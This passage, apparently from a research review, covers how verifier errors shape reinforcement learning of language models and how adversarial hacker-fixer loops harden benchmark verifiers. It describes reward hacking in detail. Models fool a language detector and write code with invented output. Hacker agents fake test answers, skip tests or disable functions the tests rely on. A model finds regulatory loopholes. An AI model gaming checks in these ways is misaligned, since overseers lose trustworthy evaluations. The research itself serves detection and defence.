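| False-positive share at the start | about 13% | about 13% |
| False-positive share at the end | 2.5% | 16.0% |
| Accuracy at the end | 97.4% | 84.0% |

The verifier had the same error rate in both columns. The ten runs behind the 16.0% ended anywhere between 2% and 56%, with a median below the starting value. At a learning rate (the size of each training step) three times as high, the wrong answer that the verifier accepted on all problems grew in all ten runs, by 60 points on average, while the separate wrong answers still shrank in every run.

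To check that the shared weights were responsible, the researchers gave each problem its own copy of the model. The number of problems that shared a wrong answer then made almost no difference. Even when all 64 problems accepted the same wrong answer, the copies reached 95.9% accuracy.

In another experiment, the researchers varied how many problems shared a wrong answer and how many wrong answers the verifier accepted on each problem. The sharing explained 43% of the variation in how much more or less common the wrong answers became relative to right ones, and the verifier's error rate explained 12%.

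### Why a shared error can grow

Online reinforcement learning compares each reward with the average. Let V be the fraction of the model's answers that the verifier accepts, and assume it is the same on every problem. Where the verifier accepts a particular wrong answer, its reward is 1 − V above average, and training pushes the answer up. Where the verifier rejects it, its reward is V below average, and training pushes it down. If m of N problems accept the answer, and the model gives it equally often on all of them, the pushes add up to

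m(1 − V) − (N − m)V = m − NV.

With 64 problems and V at 50%, an answer that 16 problems accept has a total of −16, so training makes it less likely. An answer that 48 problems accept has a total of +16, so training makes it more likely. Once V reaches 90%, that second answer's total falls to −9.6 and it starts to become less likely. An error can therefore become more common early in training and less common later. An answer that all 64 problems accept is never rejected, so it doesn't decline in this way.

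This calculation assumes that an update carries over equally between any two problems, and it leaves out other influences that Li and colleagues found to be about as large. So it indicates the direction of the effect but not its size.

The outcome also depends on where the model tends to give the wrong answer. One set of runs started from a model that gave the shared wrong answer about equally often on every problem. Training then suppressed the answer even when the filter accepted it on half of the problems. In the main experiment, earlier training had concentrated each wrong answer on the problems where the filter accepted it. When the filter accepted an answer on a quarter of the problems, those problems held about 68% of the model's total probability for that answer, so rejections on the other problems had less effect.

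Li and colleagues did not test self-training, but it should create a similar pull between problems. Making the accepted answers more likely makes all others less likely, because probabilities add up to one. If the developer keeps every accepted sample and counts each once, the first update points, on average, in the same direction as in reinforcement learning. The two methods diverge as self-training continues on the same batch.

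### Two patches that remove equally many errors

To test how this affects filter repair, the researchers trained a model on both kinds of wrong answer. The verifier accepted one string on all 64 problems and another 64 strings on one problem each, for 128 accepted errors in total. One patch made the verifier reject the shared string, and the other made it reject the 64 separate ones. Each patch halved the number of accepted errors, so an audit that counts them would rate the patches equally.

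| Learning rate | Accuracy after removing the shared error | Accuracy after removing the separate errors | Gap (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.7% | 90.9% | 8 points (4 to 13) |
| Three times as high | – | – | 38 points (22 to 55) |

The training reward would not have warned a developer, because it was at least 0.973 with either patch at both learning rates.

Only the larger gap, at the higher learning rate, is strong evidence that shared weights had an effect. A control model with separate parameters for each problem, so that problems could not influence one another, also did better with the first patch, by 6 points. That gap must come from the starting model, which was more likely to give one kind of wrong answer than the other. If the effects of the starting model and shared weights add up, shared weights account for about 32 points of the gap at the higher rate and about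 2 points at the standard rate, where the interval includes zero.

The patches therefore removed the same number of wrong answers, but f may still have differed between them, because it depends on how often the model gives each wrong answer. A developer who ran the patched verifiers on the model's own samples might have noticed part of the difference before training. Grouping the accepted errors by kind and counting the tasks each kind appears on would have revealed more.

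Several things limit how far the result generalizes. The model is tiny, the researchers planted the errors, and a shared error here is one identical string. In a language model, a shared error would more often be the same kind of mistake looking different on each task. The result also depends heavily on the learning rate. At the two highest rates, even wrong answers that only one problem accepted grew in every run. The link with sharing was more consistent. Errors that more problems shared did better in ten of the eleven training settings, and in the other one training broke down altogether. With GRPO, which samples its answers, the wrong answer that all problems accepted grew by 66 points.

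The experiment may explain why false positives stayed level on MBPP, where the accepted errors differ from task to task, while cheating took over in Countdown-Code. Li and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis, because nobody has measured how widely the errors are shared in either case. The explanation also fits MBPP imperfectly, since errors confined to one problem usually shrank in their experiment but held steady on MBPP.

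### Random errors and repeated errors

Studies reach different conclusions about accepted errors partly because they simulate different kinds of verifier mistake. A random mistake might not recur if the verifier checked the same solution again, whereas a systematic mistake depends on the solution, so it recurs whenever the model writes a similar one.

The table below shows how much this matters in ideal self-training, where the model reproduces exactly the mixture of solutions that the filter accepted in the previous round. In the first round, 5% of samples are good, and the filter always accepts 95% of good solutions and 10% of bad ones.

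| Round | False-positive share, random mistakes | False-positive share, same mistakes every time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| 2 | 17.4% | 66.7% |
| 3 | 2.2% | 66.7% |

Repeating the filter keeps removing bad solutions if its mistakes are random, because a bad solution has to pass by chance in every round. If the mistakes are systematic, the bad solutions that passed once will pass every time.

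In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion about random mistakes in online reinforcement learning. In their mathematical model of GRPO, correct solutions eventually take over whenever the verifier accepts a larger fraction of correct solutions (t) than of incorrect ones (f). A noisier verifier only slows this down. If f is greater than t, incorrect solutions take over. When the researchers trained a three-billion-parameter model on Python tasks with artificial noise, its accuracy switched from rising to falling at the predicted point.

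Their model also implies that training cannot create a solution whose starting probability is exactly zero. By this account, a newly discovered exploit was previously too rare to appear in the samples. Drawing more samples per task therefore makes a developer more likely to see the exploit before training, but also more likely to train on it.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, measured how random errors in test results affect training on MBPP. They trained an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with GRPO and reversed every test result for some groups of solutions. With up to 20% of groups reversed, the final score was within one point of the score from training without noise. With 30% it was two points lower, and at 40% and above it dropped sharply. They caution that their intervals allow larger losses, with the interval at 20% noise running from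 a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

Plesner and colleagues drew new noise each time a problem came up, so their experiment does not cover a verifier that keeps missing the same error. Their experiments with language models as verifiers come closer to that case. The best score was 90.0% when solutions were checked by running the tests, 87.1% with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 70.4% with a four-billion-parameter judge. The smaller judge lowered the score far more than moderate random noise did, but these are single runs, and the judges may simply have made more mistakes.

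### When systematic errors stall or ruin training

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted systematic mistakes in an otherwise exact verifier. They used online reinforcement learning to train two models, with 1.7 billion and 7 billion parameters, to add and subtract decimal numbers. With an exact verifier, the models' accuracy rose from about 20% to about 90%.

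Random noise only delayed this progress, as Rad and colleagues predict. Systematic false rejections also only delayed it, even when the verifier rejected every answer in English, which at first was almost all of them. The Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese. The OLMo model learned to repeat English words in a way that the language detector did not classify as English, and then kept improving at arithmetic.

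Systematic false positives did lasting harm. When the verifier also accepted answers close to the correct number, f rose to nearly 100% within about 50 steps. Almost every answer then earned a reward, and the models stopped improving. In other runs, the verifier accepted any response that contained a certain word. When the word was "Certainly", the models mostly added it to valid reasoning and levelled off below their best accuracy. When it was "python", they began to write code with invented output, and accuracy fell almost to zero.

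Egashira and colleagues attribute the difference to whether responses containing the accepted word tend to be correct. If these responses are right more often than average, rewarding the word still rewards some good reasoning. If they are usually wrong and the model already writes them often, training makes them more common. When they were usually wrong but rare, they tended to disappear before they could do harm.

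In another of their tests, training with a stricter verifier produced a worse model. The researchers started with the verifier that accepted numbers close to the correct one, and halved its range so that it accepted near misses only above the correct value, or only below it. The new verifier accepted strictly fewer wrong answers and had a lower f at the start, yet the models ended up less accurate, especially OLMo. This is probably because the range was no longer centred on the correct number, so it rewarded consistent overestimates or underestimates.

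These findings are compatible with Rad and colleagues' theory, because t and f can change during training. If a model learns to write the bad solutions that a verifier accepts, f rises until the verifier no longer accepts good solutions more often than bad ones.

When Egashira and colleagues used an exact verifier on every tenth step, the runs that had levelled off mostly recovered, with only a delay. The run that had collapsed needed the exact verifier on every second step. In most cases the models kept the habit that the faulty verifier rewarded and combined it with correct reasoning, so f still rose to 100%.

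### Patching a verifier again and again

If one patch leaves other exploits open, a developer can keep attacking and repairing the verifier. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) automated this with three language-model agents. A hacker tries to pass the verifier without doing the task, a fixer changes the verifier to block the exploit, and a solver checks that an honest solution still passes. The loop then repeats with the repaired verifier. It searches for exploits without training a model, so it doesn't test what a model would learn.

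Many tasks had several independent exploits. On one task that asks for a working virtual display, models passed by using fake software packages, a fake process or a fake program, so blocking any one of these leaves the other two.

The researchers ran the loop on KernelBench, where models write fast programs for graphics processors and all tasks share one verifier. Models stronger than those in the loop prepared a fixed set of attacks, some with hints from published exploits. Against the original verifier, 62% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's hinted attacks succeeded. The success rate fell to 17% after two iterations, rose to 41% after five, and was zero from the eighth onwards.

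The rebound occurred because the researchers had loosened some repairs that also blocked honest programs. The attacks themselves never changed. Before the loosening, the verifier from the fifth iteration accepted only 5% of the attacks, but it also rejected every honest attempt. The loop did not detect this because, to save compute, it tested each repair on only one reference program, which did not use a standard method of submission. After the researchers loosened the final version too, it accepted 98% of Gemini's honest attempts and still none of the attacks.

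The loop did not converge, even though the prepared attacks had stopped working. Its own hacker, which could read the verifier's code, was still finding new exploits when the run ended after 14 iterations. A simpler version, with a hacker that could not read the code and no sharing of repairs between tasks, stopped after two iterations because the hacker found nothing more. But 52% of the hinted attacks still worked on that verifier, so a loop may stop only because its hacker cannot find the exploits that remain.

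Results were weaker on Terminal Bench, a set of varied command-line tasks. Over 77 tasks, the attack success rate fell from 39% to 17% without hints and from 50% to 39% with hints. The pass rate of honest attempts also fell, from 76.1% to 65.2%. Attack rates like these come from models the researchers told to cheat, so they are not estimates of f for ordinary samples.

A later version of the loop rejected fewer honest solutions. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, first moved the verifier to a separate environment that receives only selected files from the model. They also reviewed each repair, tested it on known good solutions and had a model solve the task from scratch. The table gives results for 102 Terminal Bench tasks, with Claude Opus 5 as the outside attacker and a weaker model in the loop.

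| Verifier | Attacks that succeed without its code | Attacks that succeed with its code | Honest attempts accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.9% | 99.3% | 93.1% |
| Separate environment only | 30.1% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| After 2 iterations | 18.3% | 76.8% | 92.8% |
| After 5 iterations | 13.1% | 72.9% | 91.8% |
| After 10 iterations | 12.7% | 67.0% | 91.5% |
| After 15 iterations | 12.1% | 63.1% | 91.2% |

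After the fifth iteration, further repairs made little difference to an attacker that couldn't read the code. The success rate of an attacker that could read it kept falling, but most of its attempts still succeeded at the end. These attacks were new at each stage, so they are a better test than the fixed set for KernelBench.

New exploits appeared after individual patches. On a task to repair a scientific software package, the hacker first submitted its own tests in place of the real ones. When the fixer blocked that, the hacker disabled a function that the tests relied on, and then interfered with the function's replacement. In later attacks, the hacker faked the answers to the test cases, skipped tests or ended the run early. After the last repair, all three of Opus 5's attacks on this task failed.

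Zeng and colleagues compared the loop with a single large repair made after collecting up to 15 successful attacks per task. With the same checks on honest solutions, 83.3% of attacks made with access to the code still succeeded after the single repair, compared with 63.1% after the loop. Without those checks, the single repair lowered the attack success rate to 72.5%, but the share of honest attempts that passed dropped to 83.0%. Attacks collected in advance cannot reveal the weaknesses that a repair leaves or introduces.

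Adding tests does not catch every known error. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) describes a loop in which a new test counts only if the reference solution passes it and the wrong patch fails it. In one training set, the loop produced such a test for 290 of 324 confirmed wrong patches, leaving about one in ten without one.

Developers of language models have adopted similar loops. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report on a family of models, describes an agent that searched training tasks for exploits and found many that had not appeared during training. The developers repaired the tasks and ran the agent again until it found no successful exploits. The loop converged for that agent, but a different agent might still find exploits.

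*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proposes using the trained model, instead of a hacker, to tell when a repair loop has finished. Under the paper's assumptions, which include reliable feedback and perfect optimisation, once a further repair no longer changes the best possible behaviour under the reward, that behaviour is at least as good as a chosen reference. This guarantees little if the reference is poor.

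### Patching while the model trains

In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) repaired the rules during online reinforcement learning, while the model exploiting them was still learning. They built 72 simulated systems of rules, 32 of them based on real regulations with loopholes that authorities later closed. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model proposed strategies, and a second language model simulated the results and scored them. Whenever a strategy exploited a loophole, the researchers added a written rule against it to the prompt, and strategies that broke the rule then earned no reward.

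The model kept finding subtler loopholes as the rules accumulated, and many of the new rules closed only the surface form of an exploit. Training contributed to this. On the systems based on real regulations, the trained model rediscovered 61% of the known loopholes, while the same model without training found 43% when the researchers prompted it repeatedly with a growing list of rules.

This is the most direct evidence here that a learning model can keep discovering exploits after repeated patches, but the set-up strongly encouraged the model to look for them. It could read every new rule, and a strategy earned extra reward for beating the best score so far. An acceptance filter gives no such bonus, and a model that can solve the task honestly has less to gain from a new exploit. Changing the reward can still replace one exploit with another. For example, models trained on step scores went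 from splitting their steps to writing the whole solution as a single step. Cheating can also continue after a penalty has removed its visible signs.
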